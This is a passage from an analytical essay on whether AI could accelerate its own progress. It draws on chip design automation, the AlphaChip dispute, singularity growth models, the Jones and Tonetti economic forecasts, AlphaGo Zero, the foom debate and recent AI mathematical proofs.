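Those decisions also excluded some designs. For language, Zoph and Le's system rearranged simple operations inside a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. In 2017 other researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which relates all the words in a passage to one another at once and became the basis of modern language models. More computing power would not have led the earlier search to the transformer, because the transformer was outside its search space. Another Google team later started a search from the transformer and found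 a version that matched the original's translation quality with 37.6% fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

Learned optimisers come closest to CompilerTwo. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. People usually write this rule as a short formula, but a learned optimiser is a small neural network. In 2020 Luke Metz and colleagues showed that a learned optimiser could train another from scratch. Unlike a second compilation, this can produce a better optimiser than the original, but only within the form of rule that the researchers chose and on tasks like those they trained it on.

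Researchers have tried to remove the limit by widening the search space. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, assembled learning programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered simple neural networks and the standard method of training them. But useful programs are extremely rare in such a large space, and the project worked only on small tasks. Systems such as AlphaEvolve make a wide space easier to search by using language models to propose changes to code. People still have to supply the test for whether a change is an improvement.

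## Computers that help design computers

Chip design is the historical case closest to a closed feedback loop. Engineers use software to design chips, manufacturers put the chips into faster computers, and those computers run the software used to design the next chips. Chip makers have repeated this cycle for about half a century, whereas a compiler gains speed only once from compiling itself. Two researchers calculated that progress could become infinitely fast within a few years if computers did computer research. So far, chips have improved at a roughly steady exponential rate.

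### The steps that software took over

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, was released in 1971 and had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. Engineers drew its layout by hand. The largest chips now have more than 100 billion transistors, far too many to draw by hand, so designers use software known as electronic design automation.

Software took over chip design in stages. In the 1970s programs stored the drawings, simulated small circuits and checked that no wires ran too close together. In the 1980s placement programs began to decide where each part should go, and routing programs drew the wires between them. Logic synthesis spread late in that decade. An engineer now describes what a circuit should do, in a language much like a programming language, and the synthesis program turns the text into a network of "standard cells", ready-made circuits of a few transistors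 each.

Verification programs check the result. Even a circuit that only adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. The programs therefore test a sample or prove mathematically that the network matches the engineer's description, but neither method checks whether the engineer described the right circuit.

Industry estimates from around 2000 put a designer's output at about 100 transistors a month in 1981 and 5,000 in 2002. A leading chip had about 10,000 transistors in 1981 and 150 million in 2002. Automation made these larger chips possible, but they needed more designers, because transistor counts had grown 15,000-fold while each designer's output had grown only 50-fold. The work of designing a leading chip therefore rose from 100 person-months to 30,000.

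Design software also doesn't make transistors smaller. That takes research into materials, light sources and factory equipment. Computers help with this research too, but mostly by running simulations that people have set up.

### What happens if computers do the research

Suppose computer speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Computers then take over the research, initially at the same pace, and it speeds up in proportion to computer speed. The first doubling after the takeover takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … equals 4, speed becomes infinite four years after the takeover. This is the growth equation with a feedback exponent of 2.

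Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, gave a more careful version that includes money. He had taken part in the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that established AI as a field. His model has two equations:

growth rate of x = A × c

rate of change of c = R × x

Here x is the computing power a dollar buys, and c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. Both x and c start at 1. Solomonoff set the constant A so that the original community doubles x every four years, which means a community twice as large doubles it in two. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equivalent to the whole human community.

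Both quantities reach infinity for any positive R, after about 4.5 years at R = 1, 11 years at R = 0.1 and 21.5 years at R = 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices make up for most of the cut in spending.

Solomonoff guessed that 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million in about 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, his equations then reach infinity around 2036. He didn't take this literally, and noted that infinities in science usually show that the equations are no longer valid. He did think it very likely that the community would become at least 100 times as large within those 11 years.

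Even that depends on the least reliable part of the curve. In his equations, the community takes more than five years to double, then reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and 100 times after 10.9. In between, x also has to rise about a hundredfold. Manufacturers would have to double computing power per dollar nearly seven times in 13 months and sell the resulting machines, and the equations include no time for making chips.

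In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) kept human researchers in the model. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If only people add knowledge, at a constant rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers also add knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, they gradually overtake people and speed reaches infinity. The table applies his equation to a case in which people alone would double computer speed every two years.

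| Computers' contribution compared with people's | Doubling time at that point | Time left until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.8 months | 13 years |
| 10% | 21.8 months | 7 years |
| equal | 12 months | 2 years |
| 10 times | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |

Seven years before the end, the doubling time has shortened by only about two months. A long record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that no such loop is forming. But Moravec added the two contributions together, so in his model computers can replace people at every task and Amdahl's law never limits them.

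Moravec called his assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He also tried weaker assumptions. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the number of computers and the speed of each both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge and again becomes infinite in a finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) covers the cases in between and arrives at the same threshold as the growth equation, an exponent of 1.

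### Eighteen times the research

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the research behind it. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. Other choices of which research to count give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold.

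The result has held up fairly well. The blog Nintil recalculated it for 1995 to 2015 using only the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment suppliers, and found about an eightfold rise. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the interpretation, arguing that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so it's hardly surprising that the next doubling took many more people than the first. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but it doesn't change the figures.

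The steady growth rate was also partly a choice. Bloom and his co-authors point out that the industry often treated the next doubling as a target for its research. If companies hire as many researchers as the target requires, growth will be steadily exponential whether the feedback from faster computers is weak or strong.

Growth in chip performance may not have exploded because people still did the decisive work, so the feedback loop was never fully automated. Or the feedback may have been strong, but returns diminished so fast that even with 18 times as many researchers, the industry could only hold growth steady.

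On a simple reading, the estimates support the first explanation. Bloom and colleagues put β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the American economy. At 0.2, each doubling of density raises the research needed for the next one by about 15%. If computers had done all the research, and twice the density had meant twice the research speed, each doubling would have taken 57% as long as the one before. Starting from two years, the series 2 + 1.15 + 0.66 + … sums to about 4.7 years, so returns in chips were good enough for a growth explosion if computers had been able to do the research.

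The figure of 0.2 may be too low because it measures researchers' computers by what they cost, although the same money bought vastly more computing power over time. If better computers made each researcher more productive, real research effort rose much more than 18-fold, and ideas were getting harder to find faster than 0.2 implies. In the extreme case, where each researcher's output rose in full proportion to chip density, β would be about 1.2 and even a fully closed loop would have slowed down.

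The second explanation works only if each doubling of density made a researcher at least 1.7 times as productive, or about 340 times as productive between 1981 and 2002. The industry estimates that designers' productivity rose by a factor of 50 over those years, including the gains from every improvement in their software and methods. The comparison isn't conclusive, because design is only part of chip research and transistors per month is a crude measure of design productivity. But it suggests that the loop stayed weak mainly because people were still doing the decisive work.

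The returns may not stay this good. Forethought reports a similar historical figure, about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research into hardware. It expects lower returns from AI, which would supply the thinking but not the laboratories, and even lower returns as chips approach physical limits. It estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current approach and about a millionfold in all. Setting aside regulation and other human obstacles, Forethought sees about a 65% chance that better chip technology alone could drive accelerating progress.

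### AlphaChip and its critics

Google has since tried to automate a step that people often still do by hand. In 2021 its researchers described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, for placing "macros", the large blocks on a chip, which are mostly memory. One section of a chip may contain more than a hundred. AlphaChip puts the macros on a grid one at a time, and another program then fills in the standard cells. A formula scores the layout on the length of the wires, how tightly the parts are packed and how crowded the wiring is. AlphaChip learns from these scores through reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to good results more likely. Google said that in under six hours AlphaChip produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

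*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used layouts designed by AlphaChip, an AI system, in three generations of TPUs, the chips that Google uses to train AI. The number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 in the first of these generations to 15 in the second and 25 in the third.

The chip designer Igor Markov disputes that AlphaChip is any good. *The False Dawn* (Markov 2023) compares two evaluations and concludes that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a method from 1983, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, though early on it also keeps some that make the layout worse.

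Goldie and her co-authors replied that Markov had helped to write one of the two evaluations, an unpublished paper, without saying so, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The other came from a university group led by Andrew Kahng, who had also helped to develop a rival placement program. The group hadn't first trained AlphaChip on other chips, though Google considers the ability to learn from them the program's main advantage, and had used a twentieth as many processes as Google to gather experience for training. *Nature* investigated the original paper and let it stand, with an addendum. In a blind comparison inside Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 of 20 chip sections and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. Google hasn't published the layouts, and says that software licences forbid public comparisons.

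The university group has since repeated its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised in late 2025), using the version of AlphaChip that Google had trained on 20 TPU sections. The group also gave it about ten times as many of those processes as before, trained it for twice as long as Google suggests and added designs for more modern chips. Simulated annealing still produced shorter wires in seven of nine cases, although AlphaChip did better on total signal delay in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. The table shows one of these designs, a processor with four cores. The delay column gives the total lateness of signals across the chip, and one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones in the processor-hours.

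| Method | Wire (metres) | Total delay (nanoseconds) | Hours | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 33.2 | 1,487 | 64 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 11 | 896 |
| Commercial program | 23.1 | 356 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 322 | under 12 | – |

Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's score is a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip, so a system that learns to improve the score may not improve the chip much.

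These tests answer most of Google's objections, but they don't show how AlphaChip performs on Google's own designs, which aren't public. *Communications of the ACM* asked Google for benchmark results and didn't get them. The chip company MediaTek says in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that it has extended the technique. That is evidence of commercial interest, but it doesn't compare AlphaChip with other methods. Google evidently finds AlphaChip useful, but there is no good public evidence that it beats the best older methods.

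The dispute matters less for the speed of the loop than its bitterness suggests. Human experts placed the macros of each test design in under 12 hours. Amdahl's law implies that automating a step this short saves very little time in a project that lasts many months, even if the layouts are excellent.

More recent systems work on earlier stages of design. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and that engineers had checked the change and adopted it for a future TPU. AlphaChip's main developers have left to found Ricursive, which aims to automate much more of chip design. A system that could invent new chip architectures would strengthen the loop far more than one that places macros.

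### Waiting for the factory

Faster design can't remove the time it takes to make chips. A wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, typically spends about three months going through hundreds of manufacturing steps. Forethought estimates that introducing new technology into existing factories and then producing a stock of new chips takes many months.

Google's TPUs show that one step can be much faster than the whole loop. AlphaChip may need only six hours for a layout, but Google sent its three designs to the factory in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022, about 13 months apart, because each loop also included the rest of the design work and manufacturing.

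Suppose designing a chip takes 12 months, and making and installing it takes another 12. If AI reduced the design time to zero, the loop would still take a year, making it only twice as fast. Because each loop would take at least a year, Ord's theorem rules out the infinities in Solomonoff's and Moravec's models, but not faster-than-exponential growth.

New chip designs that existing factories can make avoid some of the delay, because manufacturers don't have to replace their equipment. A large increase in the number of chips usually requires new factories, which take years to build. AI might eventually shorten that time too, but this would require robots and better construction methods as well as better design software.

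## Electrification and a century of automation in the wider economy

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

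The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in his 1990 essay "The Dynamo and the Computer". In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many early users of electricity simply replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. Few owners would tear down a usable factory for this, so the change took decades. David thought the gains from computers, which had done little for measured productivity by 1990, might be delayed in a similar way.

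*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) found much faster effects where electricity arrived. It used American data from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that had needed a lot of energy before electrification with those that had needed little, in counties at different distances from early hydroelectric plants. Output per worker rose quickly and stayed higher. Factories also soon added machinery and reorganised their work, which suggests that rebuilding factories explains less of the delay than David thought.

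Fast local gains can produce slow national growth. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, reports that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from 10% to 80% between 1900 and 1930. Suppose that every factory became 30% more productive the moment it switched to electricity, and that the share of factories that had switched matched the share of power. Average productivity would have risen by only about 0.6% a year.

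The economics blogger Noah Smith generalised this pattern in November 2026 on Noahpinion. He suggests that a technology does little in an industry until it becomes useful enough to adopt, then raises productivity there very quickly, and then adds little more. Each invention therefore creates many "little local Singularities". The name is an exaggeration, because a factory can switch to electricity only once, and its switch doesn't increase the next factory's gain. But if steady national growth is the sum of many such bursts, it is steady only because they come at different times. A technology that became useful in most industries within a few years would make growth much less steady.

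### Nine tasks out of ten

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to forecast the effects of AI from past automation. Charles Jones, who introduced the research equation in 1995, and Christopher Tonetti are economists at Stanford. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, such as tilling the soil. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A new invention counts as a new way of doing an old task, so a tractor does the same task as a worker with a hoe.

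If all the tasks are equally important, total output is

output = (average of [task output]^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or higher, infinite output of a single task would make total output infinite. If σ is below 1, the tasks are weak links, and total output stays finite unless every task improves without limit.

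Suppose ten workers each do one of ten equally important tasks, and nine of the tasks become a thousand times more productive. The table shows how many times larger total output becomes.

| σ | Workers stay at their tasks | Workers move to where they help most | All ten tasks improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 24 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 61 | 1,000 |

When σ is 0, output equals that of the scarcest task, so it doesn't rise if workers stay in their current tasks. If they can move, nearly all of them join the tenth task and output rises 9.9-fold, as Amdahl's law predicts. When σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, output rises 24-fold if workers can move. Making the nine tasks infinitely productive would only raise the gain to 27-fold. Improving the tenth task a thousandfold as well would instead multiply output by a further 41.

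Jones and Tonetti's best-known examples assume that nothing else changes, so they leave out whatever displaced workers could produce elsewhere, as does the column where workers do not move. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that now account for a third of output, total output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3. Their longer simulations do let labour concentrate on the remaining tasks.

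There is reasonable evidence that σ is below 1. Studies of how easily capital can replace labour usually find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still, because those studies include the effect of firms automating more tasks. Computers' share of American business income also fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it.

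### Machines and people since 1950

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the amount of capital and labour used. They divide it as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus growth from all other sources. The machines' lead is how much faster, in percentage points a year, machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

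In American private business from 1950 to 2023, labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which let workers concentrate on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.3, this concentration added 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points of growth, leaving a baseline of about −0.1%. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so the machines' lead must have been about 3.6 points.

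| Sector | Period | Human tasks automated per year | Productivity growth per year | Machines' lead (points) | Growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
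| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns give minimum values, based on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks that need at least an average amount of labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

In this model, replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. The last column shows the outcome if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no new tasks after the first year. Private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth, because the tasks still done by people would have held back everything else. The loss is smaller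 in most other sectors, partly because the comparison for them starts in 1987, so the loss has less time to build up.

The automation rate is the weakest part of this work. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and to estimate how far firms had automated each one by various dates. They call this measurement "heroic". Their main finding, that machines improved at least 3 points a year faster than people in every sector, depends heavily on these estimates. If the true automation rates were half as high, the gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the minimum gap for software would be negative. The March draft is also preliminary. In February, they had put automation's share of past growth at around half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

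### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add an economy-wide feedback loop. Part of each year's output pays for research, which improves machines and lets them take over more tasks, including research tasks.

In one version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

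They run each version with three assumptions about the last tasks: that 3% of tasks can never be automated, that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or that machines eventually do everything. In the slower version, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth falls towards 0.5% a year if some tasks always need people, and explodes if none do. If the human share shrinks without reaching zero, growth approaches 19% a year very slowly.

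The middle case depends on a quantity called Φ (phi), which acts roughly like the feedback exponent p in the growth equation. Φ is 0.95 in the slower version and 2.06 in the faster one. With an exponent of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, the simple growth equation would reach infinity in 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because weak links slow growth.

The slower version is so close to the threshold that a small change in the automation rate could reverse its long-run result. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula gives a Φ of about 0.98 when firms automate 1.7% of human tasks a year, and 1.12, which would mean an eventual explosion, when they automate 2%. Even then, with an exponent of 1.12 and initial growth of 2%, output in the simple equation takes about 400 years to reach infinity. If automation continues at about its historical pace, the forecast of slow growth over the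 next few decades is therefore much more robust than the forecast of whether growth eventually explodes.

### What makes the path slow

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions whether it will. He was responding to an earlier draft, in which AI raised output by about 4% by 2040. He considers the model a reasonable way to measure past automation, but points out that little in it is specific to AI.

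In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, but Coey expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would be worth most. The history of the cotton industry partly supports his view. Yarn shortages drew inventors to spinning, but the power loom still needed decades of work.

The model also treats all ideas alike, so a discovery about AI speeds up AI research only by making the whole economy richer. This leaves out the shorter loop inside an AI company. Coey suggests tracking AI ideas separately, which would let the model include that loop.

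He also doubts that research will keep following its historical pattern. Jones and Tonetti set β to 3, which assumes that ideas will keep getting harder to find about as fast as they have in the American economy. Coey thinks AI might help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If this lowered β to 2 and changed nothing else, Φ in the slower version would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then eventually explode, though the simple equation implies that this would still take more than a century.

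Coey's remaining suggestions concern the human tasks. Companies could build up a stock of digital workers, as they now do with machines, and use them wherever human labour is scarce. Where people and AI do a task together, better AI would make people more productive at the tasks that remain, whereas in the model a better machine never helps a person with the same task. Coey admits that such changes are far easier to suggest than to model, and he doesn't estimate how much any of them would matter.

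The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts that robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. The post attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference, and argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link.

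This is right about Jones and Tonetti's model, where growth explodes once machines can do everything. But σ would still matter if something else improved slowly, and the post itself predicts that energy will limit growth after 2030. The post's date for robots is much less certain than its reasoning about the model. The date depends on the assumption that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work, and the post's main evidence for this is two papers on robot dexterity.

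### Bottlenecks inside research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, applies the idea of weak links to research. In its model, the speed-up from AI depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

For his main examples, he assumes that machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending and that tasks combine as a harmonic mean (σ = 0.5). The table shows how much faster research could become on the same budget if machines were infinitely productive at all the tasks they do now and any they took over from people.

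| Human research tasks taken over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| All | no limit |

The maximum rises so steeply because laboratories can put the savings from automation into the remaining tasks. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make research ten times faster, however capable it was. If it took over 80% of them, machines would only have to become about ten times as productive as they are now for the same speedup.

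Laboratories also depend on machines that are not computers, such as telescopes and particle accelerators. If AI improved only half of the machine tasks and took over no human ones, even infinite productivity in those tasks would make research 1.44 times as fast. Fields like pure mathematics and software design should gain far more than drug development, which requires many experiments.

Some evidence supports the harmonic mean. In 2019 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones studied team research in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that the harmonic mean fitted the typical field well. But they measured how the contributions of different people combine, and applying their result to automation assumes that human and machine tasks combine in the same way.

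In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones gave the example of statistical software. In seconds, a computer can run a regression on a million observations that would take a person a lifetime by hand. He doubts that economics has advanced ten times faster as a result, because economists still have to find good questions, data and explanations. This is a good example of a huge speed-up with a modest effect, though statistical software, like the spinning jenny, could do only one kind of task.

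He also describes a "double bottleneck". Even if research sped up greatly in some fields, the economy would still depend on the fields where it had not. Calculations per dollar have risen by a factor of around 10^17 in five decades, while total productivity has roughly tripled.

Obstacles outside research may also hold back growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from an American policy organisation, describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues on more than four decades of company data. They found that companies still get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that those ideas help them grow about as much as they used to. Growth was weak because of trends that affected all companies, whatever their ideas. EIG suggests slower spread of ideas between companies, an ageing population and regulation as possible causes. If this is right, AI could greatly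 increase the number of discoveries without removing what has slowed growth.

### What steady growth shows

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that saw the spread of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. By ChatGPT's estimates, people did about two thirds of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about a fifth in 2023. This is evidence against the claim that growth must accelerate once machines do most tasks.

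Automation may still have affected growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that the great inventions of the past may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might only do the same for a while longer. His view of the past fits the estimate that private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth without new automation since 1950, though that estimate depends on the same uncertain automation rates. In the published version of his argument, Jones still considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will accelerate growth, but he expects large gains only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

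The record can't show what happens when no human task remains, because people were still doing essential tasks in every year it covers. An economy where 3% of tasks will always need people and one where machines will eventually do everything can produce the same data for more than a century. Jones and Tonetti couldn't estimate the share of tasks that can never be automated, so they had to choose it. Using the record to predict the effects of full automation is like predicting the effect of improving the tenth task in the ten-task example from a history in which only the other nine had improved.

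The record is more useful for judging how long people might keep doing the remaining tasks. If firms keep automating 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the human share will fall from 19% in 2023 to 5% in about 2100. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it will reach 5% in about 2055, and at any constant rate it never reaches zero. But these dates assume that machines will keep taking over tasks gradually, as they did when each new machine could do only a few things. An AI that could learn most of the remaining tasks at about the same time would break that pattern, and Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show whether this has begun.

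## Go and mathematics: fields where AI passed human experts

In Go and in mathematical proof, AI systems went from weaker than human experts to stronger within a few years. People who expect AI to take over AI research often argue from these two fields. An essay in the Boston Review criticises an early version of the argument: people said AI would never solve Go, AI solved Go, mathematics is also a game, and so AI will solve mathematics. This argument is poor because many games have little in common with mathematics. AI has nevertheless proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A better argument would depend on what made the progress possible and whether AI research has it too.

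### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned from the games of strong human players. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which began with only the rules and random play.

AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, a feedback loop in which a program trains on games against itself. For each board position, a neural network gave every possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, and it usually chose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network made later searches stronger, which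 gave the network better moves to learn from.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that the program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, or about 19 a second. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to none in a match. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days. The table shows its progress on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The odds are calculated from the ratings, because nobody plays enough games to measure odds this long.

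| Day of training | Level reached | Elo rating | Odds against the version that beat Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The version that beat Lee | 3,739 | 1 to 1 |
| 21 | AlphaGo Master, an early 2017 version | 4,858 | about 630 to 1 |
| 40 | End of training | 5,185 | about 4,100 to 1 |

AlphaGo Zero's rating rose by about 62 points a day between days 3 and 21, and by about 17 a day after that. Growth slowed even though the feedback loop kept running. The loop improved the player but not the learning method, which stayed as DeepMind's researchers had designed it. Go also has a ceiling, which is perfect play, but it isn't known how close AlphaGo Zero came to it.

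The percentage growth rate of the odds fell, from a doubling every two days in the first 18 of those days to a doubling every seven in the next 19. A chart of the odds would still bend upwards, because they rose by about 630 in the first period and by about 3,500 in the second.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson about "foom", their word for a very sudden rise in AI capability. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected that no single AI would improve very quickly, because it would need accumulated human knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without the centuries of human knowledge about Go. It ran on four of Google's AI chips, used a single network and came from one laboratory. Over about two years, Go programs had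 gone from no match for professionals to far beyond them, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky concluded that very fast gains don't require self-improvement. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and said he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across as many tasks as the economy contains. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at jobs such as sorting lists, but they solve most problems with complicated combinations of these tools. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool, and therefore weak evidence about how many such tools a general AI would need. After an earlier advance in Go, he had argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that single innovations with very large effects are rare and that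 most progress comes from many small ones.

Hanson was right that a Go program couldn't settle this question. Evidence from language models has since partly supported both him and Yudkowsky. One general method now produces essays, computer code and proofs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. In Hanson's favor, these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, unlike AlphaGo Zero, and no company has pulled far ahead of all the others. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic announced results on the same famous mathematical problem within eleven weeks of each other.

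### From Olympiad problems to the Millennium Prizes

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, but notes that Olympiad problems have known answers and research problems don't. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, commented in July 2025 that it was obvious an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. Willison listed obstacles such as long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but an AI-assisted proof appeared sixteen months later.

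On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that an internal AI system proved the equations can develop a singularity in finite time, where the smooth motion they describe breaks down. According to Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a newsletter on mathematics and AI, 10,000 autonomous agents worked on the problem under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The essayist and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says the work took 88 hours. If every agent worked throughout, the total was about a hundred years of agent time.

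OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is therefore probably right, but the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof.

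On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported soon afterwards that the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

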